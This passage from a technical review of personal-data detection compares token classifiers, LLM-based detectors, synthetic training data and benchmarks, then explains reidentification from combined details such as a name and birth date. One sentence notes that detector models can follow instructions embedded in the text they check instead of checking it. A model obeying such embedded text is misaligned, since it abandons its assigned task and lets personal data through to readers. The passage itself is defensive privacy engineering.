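Privacy Filter is designed to give each token only one label, so it cannot return nested spans like these. Token classifiers can also be designed to assign several labels. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a classifier from the technology company Cisco that gives each token 12 separate scores, one per type of personal data. If someone uses an American Social Security number as a tax number, this classifier can mark the same digits as both.

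An operator who wants GLiNER2-PII to detect only birth dates and phone numbers passes in the names of those two types, and can add a short description of each. An operator could also ask for a type outside the model's 42, such as "choir membership number". It is unclear how well that would work, because the developers evaluated the model on only seven common types, such as names, email addresses and phone numbers.

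That evaluation used SPY, a set of legal questions and medical consultations. On 100 documents of each kind, Zaratiana and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.471, counting a span as correct only if its type and both ends match exactly. Recall was about 0.70 and precision about 0.35, so nearly two in three of the spans the model marked counted as wrong. The F1 score is not directly comparable with Privacy Filter's 0.926, which comes from a different test.

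Supplying the types has a price in computing time, because the network has to process them again with every text, and long descriptions cost more than short names. But other parts of the design can matter more. Hsu and Berlin timed four detectors on 600 chatbot conversations, all on the same graphics processor:

| Detector | Parameters | Peak memory | Median time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Berlin | 141 million | 0.33 GiB | 19.9 ms |
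| GLiNER2-PII | 307 million | 5.77 GiB | 26.6 ms |
| NVIDIA's GLiNER model | 445 million | 11.03 GiB | 76.5 ms |
| Privacy Filter | 1.4 billion (50 million active) | 6.25 GiB | 173.9 ms |

Privacy Filter was the slowest, even though it uses the fewest parameters per token, according to OpenAI's figure. The times include splitting the text into tokens and assembling the spans, so the software around the model may account for part of the delay. The Cisco model was the fastest, but the 12 types of data it detects are all numbers and electronic addresses, such as card numbers, passport numbers and email addresses. In the example sentence, it could find only the phone number.

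The Cisco model's developers base their main claim on recall when a detector may wrongly flag at most 0.1% of ordinary conversations for each type of personal data. Each detector had only to recognise that a type was present, not find the exact span. The Cisco model had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons using Hsu and Berlin's labels, and in 9 of 14 using the test sets' original labels.

### Synthetic training data

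All these models need training texts with every personal detail marked. Real examples are scarce because organisations are least free to share the most useful ones. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) points out that publishing the labels alongside a text can also increase the risk that someone identifies the people in it. Developers therefore mostly train on texts about invented people.

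One way to make labeled examples is to insert made-up personal details into text that has no real ones. The program that inserts the details records where each one goes, so the text needs no separate labeling. OpenAI did this with public datasets, varying the formats of the inserted details, and then discarded any example in which a detail was missing or an unplanned one had appeared. Where public data had no labels, OpenAI had a model from its GPT-5 family add them, using two prompt formats and two levels of reasoning effort.

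Zaratiana and colleagues had a large language model write whole documents and mark the entity spans in them. For each document, their software randomly chose which entity types to include or exclude, the kind of document (such as an invoice or a support ticket), the locale and the tone. The model ran at a temperature of 0.01, at which it gives almost the same answer each time to the same prompt, so nearly all the variety had to come from these random choices. This produced 4,910 texts in English, French, Spanish, German, Italian, Portuguese and Dutch, which no human checked. Some collections are far larger, such as the one million synthetic documents in 17 languages presented in *Meddies-PII* (2026).

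Language models can also label real text instead of generating the text themselves. Graehl did this with web pages, court judgments and medical case reports in 35 languages. Labelling one batch of 49,812 texts would cost about $53 at September 2026 prices, or a tenth of a cent per text. The finished detector reached an F1 of 0.882 on human-labelled text in seven languages. The scoring was lenient: it ignored the type of personal data and required the marked and true regions to overlap by at least 80%.

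Human labels were still useful alongside cheaper labels from language models. When Graehl added human-labelled collections to the training data, F1 rose by ten points on human-labelled tests but hardly changed on text labelled by language models. The most likely explanation is that people and language models differ on what counts as personal data, and a detector learns the standard used in its training labels.

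A detector can also do very well on synthetic text and much worse on other text. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) describes a detector trained on 821 synthetic German medical documents. It found 99.8% of the characters that belonged to personal details in other synthetic documents from the same source, but 84.4% in clinical notes that other people had written independently, so the share it missed rose from 0.2% to 15.6%. The second result is still respectable for a model that had seen no real notes, but the first alone would badly understate how much personal data the detector misses.

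One problem is that some synthetic sentences make no sense. AI4Privacy, a popular synthetic dataset, includes the sentence "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" and labels the last word "passport number". Nothing in the sentence indicates a passport, so a detector trained on labels like this has to guess the type from the number itself. Hsu and Berlin wrote a detailed definition for each of their 12 types and had GPT-5 Mini relabel the data using those definitions. For passports, driving licences, payment cards, Social Security numbers and tax numbers, between 59% and 86% of the examples had the label only in the original version. Only 0.24% of those examples contained a word naming the type, such as "passport", compared with 54.2% of the examples that had the label in both versions.

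Hsu and Berlin used the same method to combine 77 public datasets, with 1.12 million examples, under one label policy. The new labels are also open to dispute. Two other language models were given a sample of the cases where the new labels differed from AI4Privacy's, and they chose the new labels in 68% and 72% of them.

### When the operator's policy differs

A token classifier learns its label policy from its training data. Privacy Filter has only one type for dates, so a clinic cannot use it to mask birth dates and keep appointment dates. Software that runs afterwards can ignore a whole type, but it needs its own detector to separate kinds of data within a type. OpenAI states that changing the policy requires fine-tuning, or further training on examples labelled the way the operator wants.

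OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on SPY, a dataset that counts a detail as personal data only if it belongs to the person asking the question. If Anna Kowalska asks a lawyer about her neighbour and gives both names, marking the neighbour's name counts as an error. SPY also contains unusual kinds of account number. As released, Privacy Filter had a token-level F1 of 0.545. Fine-tuning on 1% of the training data raised it to 0.879, and 10% raised it to 0.962. Precision rose from 0.414 to 0.963, so many of the original "errors" were probably real personal data that SPY's policy leaves out. Fine-tuning is a quick remedy for operators who have labelled examples, but most lack them.

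Supplying the types at run time solves the clinic's problem in principle, because GLiNER2-PII has a separate `date_of_birth` type. It does not solve SPY's problem, because "details of the person asking" is not an entity type. This mismatch may partly explain GLiNER2-PII's low precision on SPY, though Zaratiana and colleagues attribute it to a tendency to mistake product names, organisations and common nouns for people. An operator could try to describe the policy in words, but Zaratiana and colleagues report no test of whether descriptions change what the model marks.

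Anyone who has to label examples anyway could start from a model other than Privacy Filter. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model with no special training in privacy, and compared it with Privacy Filter as released. XLM-RoBERTa did better after training on about 100 labelled examples of customer support text in French, German or Spanish, about 500 of general English text, or about 1,000 of medical text. The comparison somewhat favoured XLM-RoBERTa, because Uppala counted any overlap with a true span as correct for that model but required exact boundaries from Privacy Filter. The version of XLM-RoBERTa that did better also only had to separate personal data from other text, without naming the type. After training on 100 examples of general text, its F1 was 0.634, compared with 0.360 when it had to learn 17 types.

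Hsu and Berlin prefer to keep policy out of the detector as far as possible. Their model marks a company's phone number as readily as a private one, while Privacy Filter's definition covers only numbers associated with a private person. An operator can discard unneeded marks later, but cannot recover a number that the detector never marked. However, a later program must then use the surrounding text to work out whether 07700 900142 belongs to Anna Kowalska or to a taxi firm.

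## Detection by general-purpose language models

An LLM detector is a general-purpose large language model prompted to list the personal data in a text. Its main attraction is that it can follow new instructions without new training examples. For example, a clinic that wants to mask birth dates but keep appointment dates can add the sentence "Mark a date only if it is someone's date of birth" to the prompt.

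Using a language model saves more work as the number of entity types grows. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026) describes a search for 66 types of personal data in web pages linked from text messages. Rules would have required hand-written patterns for every type in several languages, so the researchers used a language model to find candidates and then checked them by hand. General models also cover languages that specialised models handle poorly. For *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026), researchers used the open model Qwen3 to find names in languages with no reliable named-entity model.

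General models can also use knowledge of ordinary life. If a chatbot writes that Anna Kowalska's number is "oh double seven, double oh, nine double oh, one four two", a pattern that searches for digits will miss it, but a general model has probably been trained on enough English to recognise a phone number.

### The prompt and the returned list

*Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairly typical prompt from Rescriber, a tool that removes personal data from what people type to chatbots. The prompt lists 20 types of personal data, with short definitions for the broader ones but not for types like "email". The 8-type and 42-type schemes leave out two of these types, health information and demographic attributes such as ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. The prompt also includes some label policy, namely that the information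 should relate to a real person outside a public context and that each item should be as short as possible.

The model replies in JSON, a standard format for structured data. For the example sentence, a correct reply would be:

```
{"results": [
  {"entity_type": "NAME", "text": "Anna Kowalska"},
  {"entity_type": "TIME", "text": "03/04/1987"},
  {"entity_type": "GEOLOCATION", "text": "Leeds"},
  {"entity_type": "PHONE_NUMBER", "text": "07700 900142"}
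]}
```

Ordinary software then searches the sentence for each string. It finds "Leeds" at character 47, and the string is five characters long, so the span is 47 to 52.

Asking the model for character positions would avoid having to search the text for the strings it returns, but it works badly. Models process tokens, not characters, so the positions they return are more or less guesses. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) compared the options on 7,523 texts in 13 languages, in which the models had to mark people, organisations and places. Partial overlaps received credit in proportion to the number of characters. GPT-5-mini reached an F1 of 0.383 when it returned positions, 0.790 when it returned strings, and 0.743 when it copied out the whole text with tags around each name.

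Tagging was the most consistent method across the four tasks in the study, but it produces much more output. From the reply formats that Semin and colleagues used, they estimated the length of a reply in characters:

- tagged copy: n + 28m
- list of strings: 13 + m(29 + l)

Here n is the length of the text, m is the number of spans and l is their average length. The example sentence has 88 characters and four spans with an average length of 10, so the tagged copy takes 200 characters and the list takes 169. If the same four details appeared in a 3,000-character answer, the tagged copy would grow to 3,112 characters, while the list would stay at 169. The longer output costs more and takes longer to generate.

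### Altered, repeated and invented strings

Language models tend to make small corrections to text they copy. In one of the texts, the French town of Saint-Gaudens appeared as "Saint - Gaudens", with spaces around the hyphen. Llama 3.3 recognised it as a place but returned "Saint-Gaudens", which does not occur in the text, so the search failed. The same could happen if a model returned Anna Kowalska's number as "07700900142", and the filter would then leave the number visible even though the model had found it.

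A more tolerant search, such as one that ignores spaces and punctuation, fixes many of these cases but can also match the wrong words. Semin and colleagues propose LogitMatch, which prevents the error by making the model, while it writes a string, continue only with the characters that come next in the original text. This rules out altered strings, but the effect on accuracy was mixed. F1 for names fell from 0.817 to 0.798 with Llama 3.3, and rose from 0.882 to 0.898 with Gemma 4 in a version that also numbered repeated strings. The method needs the model's scores for each possible next token, which some models, such as GPT-5-mini, do not provide.

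Repeated strings cause a different problem. If a model returns "May" as a name from "May can move in after 3 May," the search finds two matches and cannot determine which one the model labelled. Semin and colleagues had models add a number to identify the occurrence, which raised GPT-5-mini's F1 from 0.484 to 0.764 on an artificial task full of repeated words. It made little difference on ordinary names, because few of them were ambiguous in this way. An output filter can mask every match, which here would also hide a harmless month. Masking every match works less well for very short strings, because a child's age, "7", may also be a house number.

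Sometimes a model returns a string that matches nothing in the text, even approximately. Masking software can discard this invented string without harm, but a filter that blocks any answer with a non-empty list would block even a clean answer. An exact search can't distinguish an invented string from an altered copy of a real detail, so discarding every unmatched string risks missing personal data. It seems safer to search for approximate matches first and send any strings still unmatched to a second check. The operator also needs a rule for replies that are not valid JSON, since these yield no list.

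### A label policy in plain words

A hospital study gives the clearest example of how much a few lines of instruction can change detection. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Houston, containing 5,322 marked personal details. The basic prompt listed the 18 kinds of identifier in the American health privacy rules, and a detail counted as found if it no longer appeared in the masked note.

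With that prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 211 details. Of these, 61 were local identifiers, such as building names and "TCH", which staff use for Texas Children's Hospital. The 18 categories alone give a model little indication that "TCH" is identifying. Palacios and colleagues then added four categories to the prompt, including institution names and building names, and the model caught 48 of the 61.

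The longer prompt also made the model mask more harmless text, which lowered precision from 0.881 to 0.807. Adding examples of text to leave unmasked, such as drug doses and clock times, raised precision to 0.829, with recall at 0.969. The 0.829 probably understates precision, because the human annotators had missed many local identifiers too. An expert reviewed 49 supposed false alarms and judged them all to be real identifiers.

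These gains are likely to be smaller on other data, since Palacios and colleagues wrote the extra instructions after studying errors on the same notes. The best wording also depended on the model. The full set of instructions raised the precision of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B from 0.198 to 0.924, while adding only the four categories lowered MiniMax M2.5's recall by 0.141.

A prompt therefore needs testing like any other software. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) evaluates a tool that hides names and other signs of race in case files before prosecutors decide on charges. Its first version had sensible-looking prompts and still let race-related information through in 30.0% of cases. (On names alone, another tool running GPT-5.4 missed at least one in 22.8% of cases, against 66.6% for Privacy Filter.)

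### RECAP: patterns first, then a language model

An operator does not have to choose between rules and a language model. Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection*, built a system called RECAP that covers more than 300 entity types in 13 locales, among them Polish in Poland and Portuguese in Brazil. It needs no training. Each locale has its own patterns and its own prompts, and the system works in three phases:

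1. **Detection.** Regular expressions look for everything with a fixed format, such as national identity numbers. Meanwhile GPT-4o reads the whole text and lists names, addresses, usernames and passwords. The prompt for names includes local conventions, for example that Vietnamese family names come first.
2. **Choosing a label.** Many identity numbers are just strings of digits, so several patterns often match the same one. GPT-4o receives the text, the span and the competing labels, and picks one.
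3. **Clearing up.** A fixed rule removes lower-priority spans that lie inside longer ones. In "24 Lincoln Avenue, NY", it drops the label "age" from "24" and keeps the address. For the remaining ages and card security codes, GPT-4o reads the sentence before and the sentence after, and confirms or rejects the label.

Rajgarhia and colleagues tested RECAP on about 1,500 texts that experts had written and filled with made-up personal data. A span had to match exactly at both ends. The scores are averages over the 13 locales, weighted by size:

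| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named-entity models | 0.395 | 0.362 | 0.360 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.795 | 0.437 | 0.558 |
| RECAP after detection | 0.516 | 0.522 | 0.511 |
| RECAP after choosing labels | 0.584 | 0.601 | 0.585 |
| RECAP after clearing up | 0.729 | 0.605 | 0.657 |

Combining patterns with GPT-4o, without the later phases, gave a lower F1 than GPT-4o alone. The patterns found more of the personal data, but they also produced so many false alarms that these outweighed the gain. The later phases removed false alarms, and the last one did so with almost no effect on recall. The finished system is still slightly less precise than GPT-4o alone. Its advantage is that it finds more personal details, though it still misses about four in ten.

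Rajgarhia and colleagues report that RECAP beat GPT-4o by 17% and the named-entity models by 82%. The comparison with GPT-4o is fairer because GPT-4o had to look for all 300 types. The named-entity models typically have labels only for people, organisations, places and miscellaneous names, so they could not have found most of those types, and the 82% figure means little. GPT-4o was already more than a year old when the study appeared in October 2025. A stronger model might need less help from patterns, or might do the later checks better, but the study does not show which.

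### AmBench: names one letter away from something else

A general model ought to have its clearest advantage over rules in detecting names. Pham and colleagues tested this with AmBench, a set of more than 12,000 real names that each differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. For example, "Adomite" is a surname, and adamite is a mineral.

The researchers put each name into five short texts that could describe either a person or a thing. One text for mineral-like names begins "I am currently searching for" and adds that the subject may hold secrets. Two people checked that the texts could be read both ways. Combining the names with the texts gave roughly 60,000 test cases, and 200 common American first names served as a comparison.

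All 12 models received the Rescriber prompt, and the table shows seven of them. A name counted as found only if the model listed it as a name. The last column gives the share of listed names that were wrong.

| Model | Recall, common names | Recall, AmBench names | Recall, mineral-like names | Wrong names, AmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.996 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.04% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.991 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.54% |
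| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.993 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.08% |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.02% |
| GPT-4o | 0.981 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.02% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.962 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.865 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 4.53% |

Pham and colleagues report a drop from common names of 20 to 40%. That range weights the five groups equally, although there are 5,245 syndrome-like names and only 589 mineral-like ones. The table weights the groups by size, which makes the drop look smaller for most models. Llama 3.1 8B is the exception, with no drop, but it did worst on common names and often made names up.

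The type of error a model makes affects whether a filter can still mask a name. DeepSeek R1 labelled 54% of the organisation-like names as organisations, so a filter that masks organisations would still hide them. GPT-4o left 84% of the mineral-like names off its list, so no later step could mask them. Most models also treated at least 10% of the names inconsistently across texts of the same kind, missing a name in one text but detecting it in another.

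The test is arguably unfair, because the texts deliberately leave out the evidence that would show whether a name refers to a person. A survey of 204 people partly supports this objection. Respondents judged the names that models often got wrong to be people's names only 66% of the time, compared with 97% for common names. But they also classified 40% of the names of real places, companies and minerals as people's names, so they were not especially good judges. A privacy filter could also mask any unfamiliar capitalised word that might reasonably be a person's name, without needing to be certain, but most of these models tended not to do this by default.

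Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to consider whether unusual words might be names raised its recall from 0.78 to 0.82, and a worked example with the name "Italys" raised it to 0.95. The example closely resembled the test, so 0.95 is best read as an upper limit.

Newer models have closed much of the gap. Within the Gemini family, recall on AmBench names rose from 0.59 for 1.5 Pro to 0.81 for 2.5 Pro. In an addendum to the paper, Pham and colleagues report 0.92 to 0.93 for Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash, with 0.0% wrong names. Both models beat Flair, a conventional named-entity model whose recall of 0.83 had been higher than that of most of the language models. OpenAI's models improved less evenly, since GPT-5 barely passed GPT-4o while the smaller GPT-5-mini did far better than both. Pham and colleagues conclude that the benchmark now needs to be harder.

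General-purpose models had less success with usernames. GPT-5-mini's recall was 0.37 on about 4,400 Reddit usernames that read like ordinary phrases, such as "show-me-the-honey", compared with 0.87 on the usernames of very active users. Models can also miss personal data in text that reads like an instruction, because they may follow the instruction instead of checking the text.

### Cost, delay and variation

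Palacios and colleagues timed the models on 49 further hospital notes, processed one after another through Amazon's cloud service in June 2026:

| Model | Cost per note | Average time per note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.0437 | 8.3 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.0087 | 5.6 s |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.0034 | 7.8 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | $0.0034 | 4.0 s |

A small token classifier on the hospital's own machine took 0.9 seconds per note, including the time to load it. Using Sonnet 4.6 to check a million chatbot answers a day, each about as long as a note, would cost about $8,700 a day. The models in this test had to rewrite each note in full with the personal details masked, so having them return only a list of the strings to mask would be cheaper and faster. A delay of a second or two would still be noticeable in a conversation, though it hardly matters when a hospital processes its archive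 overnight.

A language model can also give different results for the same text. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely next token, does not fully prevent this. Cloud services run requests on different hardware, and tiny rounding differences can change one token, which may then change everything after it. The overall effect can be small. Over five runs on the 100 notes, Sonnet 4.6's F1 varied by only about 0.001. But a stable overall score does not guarantee that the filter will treat any one phone number the same way twice, and an auditor may ask about that number. Results can also change when a provider updates a model without changing its name.

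Adding a second model to check the first made the results less stable. When Opus 4.8 reviewed what Sonnet 4.6 had masked, F1 on a subset of ten notes ranged from 0.890 to 0.942 between runs. None of the 14 arrangements with several calls averaged better than a single call with a good prompt.

### One more copy of the text

When an LLM detector runs on another company's servers, each request also creates more copies of the personal data. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) points out that an organisation has to protect and eventually delete each copy. This objection is strongest for a filter on prompts, whose purpose may be to keep data away from an outside company. It is weaker for an output filter, because a language model wrote the text. If the same company hosts both models, the filter creates another log but doesn't send the data to anyone new.

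A contract can reduce the risk further. Palacios and colleagues used Amazon's service under an agreement that Amazon would not keep the notes or train on them. An operator who does not want to rely on a contract can run an open model locally. DeepSeek V3.2 found 98.3% of the details in the hospital notes with the basic prompt, but it has 685 billion parameters and needs several expensive processors. The much smaller gpt-oss-20B can run on one processor and did well on AmBench, but on the hospital notes it often used up its output limit on reasoning and returned incomplete text.

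## Why a name with a date of birth is more sensitive than either alone

A filter that judges spans one at a time might pass "Anna Kowalska" because many women have that name, and "03/04/1987" because many people have that date of birth. Together, the two may fit only one person in the country. Critics of item-by-item detection conclude that a filter should protect the combination. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, reflects this view by defining a quasi-identifier as a set of details that together point to one person or nearly so, while Vats and colleagues use the term for single details such as a city.

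### How many people fit

About 69 million people live in the United Kingdom. If 3,000 of them were called Anna Kowalska (an invented figure), someone who knew only the name would have 3,000 candidates. Eighty years contain about 29,200 possible birth dates, so someone who knew only the date of birth would have about 2,400 candidates (69,000,000 / 29,200).

Each of the other 2,999 Anna Kowalskas has a 1 in 29,200 chance of sharing this one's birth date:

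expected number of others = 2,999 / 29,200 ≈ 0.10

chance that there are none = (1 − 1/29,200)<sup>2,999</sup> ≈ 0.90

So the pair is unique about 9 times in 10. The result depends on how common the name is:

| People with the name | Expected others with the same birth date | Chance that the pair is unique |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 300 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 30,000 | 1.03 | 36% |

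A name needs about 20,000 bearers before the pair is more likely to be shared than unique.

The calculation assumes that births are spread evenly over the 80 years and that names are independent of age. Births are spread almost evenly within a year. Golle (2006) also assumes this in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, citing American figures in which births hardly vary by month and only a little by weekday. The assumption fails across years, because there are far fewer people aged 79 than 39. Fewer people therefore share an old person's birth date, so an old person's name and birth date together are unique more often than the table suggests.

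Names also go in and out of fashion, which makes people with the same name more likely to share a date of birth. If all 3,000 Anna Kowalskas were born within the same 20 years, their births would be spread over only about 7,300 dates. The average number of others born on the same date as any one of them would rise to 0.41, and her name and date of birth would be unique to her about two times in three. Migration could produce a cluster like this if most of them came to Britain as young adults in the same decade. Recorded dates cluster too, because some authorities enter 1 January when they don't know someone's birthday.

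### k-anonymity

K-anonymity is the usual measure of how well someone is hidden. A person is k-anonymous if k people, including them, share all the disclosed details. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record shares its identifying details with at least k − 1 others. By the figures above, Anna Kowalska is 3,000-anonymous if an answer gives only her name, about 2,400-anonymous if it gives only her birth date, and usually 1-anonymous if it gives both.

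A high k makes people harder to identify but does not always protect sensitive information about them. Suppose a clinic's list shows five women with the same birth year and postcode, and all five have asthma. Each is 5-anonymous, yet anyone who knows one woman's birth year and postcode, and knows that she is on the list, can infer that she has asthma.

### Birth date, sex and ZIP code

In the 1990s many American states released hospital records without names but with each patient's birth date, sex and ZIP code. Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the same three details alongside names and addresses. Anyone with both files could match them and attach a name to a diagnosis. According to AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a page from a project that Sweeney leads, she used this method to find the medical information of William Weld, a former governor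 of the state.

To estimate how many Americans were exposed, Sweeney used counts from the 1990 census. For each ZIP code and age band, she compared the number of residents with the number of possible combinations of sex and birth date. The band from 25 to 34 has 2 × 365 × 10 = 7,300 combinations. If a ZIP code had no more than 7,300 residents of that age, she counted all of them as probably unique, and otherwise she counted none. This gave 216 million of 248 million people, or 87%. The share fell to 53% when she used the town instead of the ZIP code, and to 18% when she used the county.

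Golle repeated the exercise with the 2000 census, which gives the number of men and women of each age in each area. If n residents have the same sex and birth year, the expected number who share their birthday with none of the others is:

n × (364/365)<sup>n − 1</sup>

With 100 such residents, about 76 are unique. Adding up these numbers across the country gave the following shares of the population:

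| Disclosed along with sex | With ZIP code | With county |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Year and month | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Full date | 63.3% | 14.8% |

Golle also got 61% for 1990 and could not explain the gap between that and Sweeney's 87%, though he suspected the coarse age data in the earlier census. Sweeney's counting rule probably accounts for much of it. Take a ZIP code with 7,000 residents aged 25 to 34. The rule counts all of them as unique, but if birthdays are spread evenly, only about 2,700 are. With 7,500 residents, the rule counts none as unique, though about 2,700 still are. Most age bands fell below the rule's cutoff, so the errors mostly pushed the total up. Golle's figure is the better one to quote, and it still covers nearly two in three Americans.

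People whose details are not unique may still share them with only a few others. In the table, 43.6% of Americans were in a group of five or fewer people with the same sex, county and full birth date. Among those over 60, the share was 63%. Keeping the birth year but dropping the day and month appears to be a simple remedy, since the median American under 50 shared a sex, ZIP code and birth year with about 200 people.

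### From unique to named

To put a name to a record that is unique in the population, someone needs a second list that contains the same details and the person's name. Sweeney's team tried this on the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers make their DNA data public. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that about 579 of the 1,130 volunteers reviewed had given a ZIP code, birth date and sex. The team named 241 of them, or 42%. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, counting nicknames and variants of first names as matches.

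The Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, accepts the result in *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* but denies that it is an indictment of de-identification. That seems fair, because the volunteers had published the full dates and ZIP codes that Golle's table suggests making less precise. But when a chatbot writes such details in text for people to read, they stay that precise unless a filter changes them.

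A chatbot's answer often includes the name already, so a reader can use it to look up more about the person. Searching a leaked customer database for the name alone returns a long list of Anna Kowalskas. With the birth date as well, the reader can pick out the right one and find her address, purchases or debts.

### The pair in identity checks

A name and birth date also work together as a weak password, which their owner can never change. When someone phones a doctor's surgery or a bank, the person who answers commonly asks for both before discussing the record. The pair does not have to be unique, because an impostor only needs to match one account. A filter therefore has a reason to hide a birth date even when the name is unique and already identifies the person.

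Official guidance gives some support for this argument. McCallister, Grance and Scarfone (2010) point out in NIST's *Guide to Protecting the Confidentiality of Personally Identifiable Information (PII)* that many websites use background details, such as a place of birth or a parent's middle name, to verify people who request a new password. They conclude that a detail can be more sensitive because of what people might do with it elsewhere. The US Department of Homeland Security groups birth dates with two familiar answers to security questions, a mother's maiden name and the last four digits of a Social Security number.

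This supports the mechanism, but it does not show how often a name and a birth date are enough for fraud. Many organisations also ask for an address or send a code to the customer's phone, so the pair is probably more useful for starting an impersonation than for completing one. If so, the example sentence is more sensitive than its first two spans alone, because it also includes a town and a phone number.

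### American lists of pairs

McCallister and colleagues tell American agencies to judge how sensitive each field is on its own, and then how sensitive the fields are together. A name with a credit card number can be more sensitive than either alone. A ZIP code and a birth date together can identify someone indirectly, while an area code and a person's sex usually cannot.

The Department of Homeland Security's staff guide, *Handbook for Safeguarding Sensitive Personally Identifiable Information* (2012), classes some details, such as passport numbers, as sensitive by themselves. Others, including a date of birth, become sensitive "if paired with another identifier". The handbook treats a name as ordinary PII. WCAPDD's *Attachment C Key Terms Participant Confidentiality Agreement Policy* (2023), which repeats Department of Labor definitions, also classes first and last names as non-sensitive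 but states that a combination of non-sensitive details may need protection.

The DHS rule treats a name and a birth date as sensitive if they belong to the same person, which a programmer could implement in a few lines of code. Sensitivity labels on single spans, such as the tiers from Vats and colleagues, cannot express this rule because they ignore the rest of the text. But a rule based on listed pairs treats common and rare names alike, and it misses a person who is identifiable from the combination of their job, village and birth year.

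### The European test of identifiability

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, part of its explanatory preamble, whether someone is identifiable depends on the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, taking account of cost, time and technology. "A woman in Leeds born on 3 April 1987" can therefore be personal data without a name. Leeds has about 800,000 inhabitants, so the description fits about 14 women, and a reader who also knows where she works may be able to identify her. The GDPR does not list pairs of details that are sensitive together, and adding her name does not move the details into a stricter legal class, but Article 32 requires security that suits the risk.

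The test does not specify whose means of identifying a person count. The EU Court of Justice addressed this in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors. It sent some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the key. The Court held that such coded data is not personal data for everyone in every case. The comments remained personal data for the Board, which could look up who wrote them. They were personal data for Deloitte only if it had realistic means of identifying the commenters. The Board still had to tell the commenters who would receive their data, because that duty depends on the Board's own position when it collects the data.

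According to an analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Court had taken a similar position for years, and many regulators and lower courts had largely ignored it. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have written that position into the definition of personal data. Germany's *German Proposal on Drafting Language* (2026) welcomed that aim and called paragraph 86 of the judgment crucial for "relative anonymity".

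The member states rejected that change. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), by June the Commission's idea survived only in a new Recital 27a, under which an organisation should consider its "actual technical, organisational and legal capabilities". EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects even to the recital in its *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026), because coded datasets often remain identifiable once someone correlates them with other data. For its *Ranking* (2026), the campaign group noyb counted more than 1,000 amendments proposed in the European Parliament. On 17 November, the German news page *Digitaler Omnibus* still described the GDPR changes as planned.

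A relative test would help the operator of a public chatbot less than it would help Deloitte, because the operator sends its answers to readers it does not know. Even if the operator cannot identify Anna Kowalska, a reader who knows her, such as her former husband, might be able to.

### Scoring a person instead of a span

A filter that protects combinations could work in four steps:

1. **Find spans.** Any of the detectors in the earlier sections can do this.
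2. **Group them by person.** The software works out that "Anna Kowalska", "Ms Kowalska" and "she" are the same woman, and which details are hers.
3. **Score each group.** It estimates how many other people fit all the details, and checks for pairs that work in identity checks.
4. **Decide.** If too few people fit, it masks or coarsens details until enough do.

Grouping details by person is the step most prone to error. In "Anna Kowalska lives with her brother Piotr, who was born on 03/04/1987", the date is Piotr's. If the software assigns it to Anna, it may mask a detail unnecessarily and leave Piotr exposed. When it is unclear whom a detail belongs to, the cautious choice is to treat all the details in an answer as one person's, although this hides more than necessary when the answer is about several people.

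For the score, a simple estimate multiplies the population by the share of people who have each detail. Here are the results for Anna Kowalska, with the same figures as before:

| Details left in the answer | Expected number of other people who fit |
|---|---|
| Name, birth date, town | 0.001 |
| Name, birth date | 0.10 |
| Name, birth year, town | 0.4 |
| Birth date, town | 27 |
| Name, town | 35 |
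| Birth year, town | 10,000 |

If the operator wants at least ten other people to match the details left visible, the filter can leave the name and the town but must mask the birth date. Shortening the date to "1987" is not enough, because the name, town and year together still match fewer than one other person. The filter must mask the phone number regardless, since it is a direct identifier. The output would be "Anna Kowalska was born on [DATE], lives in Leeds and can be reached on [PHONE]", which is more useful than a sentence with all four details masked.

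Multiplying the frequencies of details gives the wrong count when the details depend on each other. If Britain has 300,000 Annas and 6,000 people with the surname Kowalska, multiplying predicts about 26 people with both names. But Anna is a common name among Polish women, so the true number might be 300. This error makes the filter too strict, which is safer than making it too lenient. Using the wrong population is more dangerous. If the conversation is about a choir with 60 members, a reader has to pick out one person from 60 rather than from 69 million, and a birth year alone may be enough.

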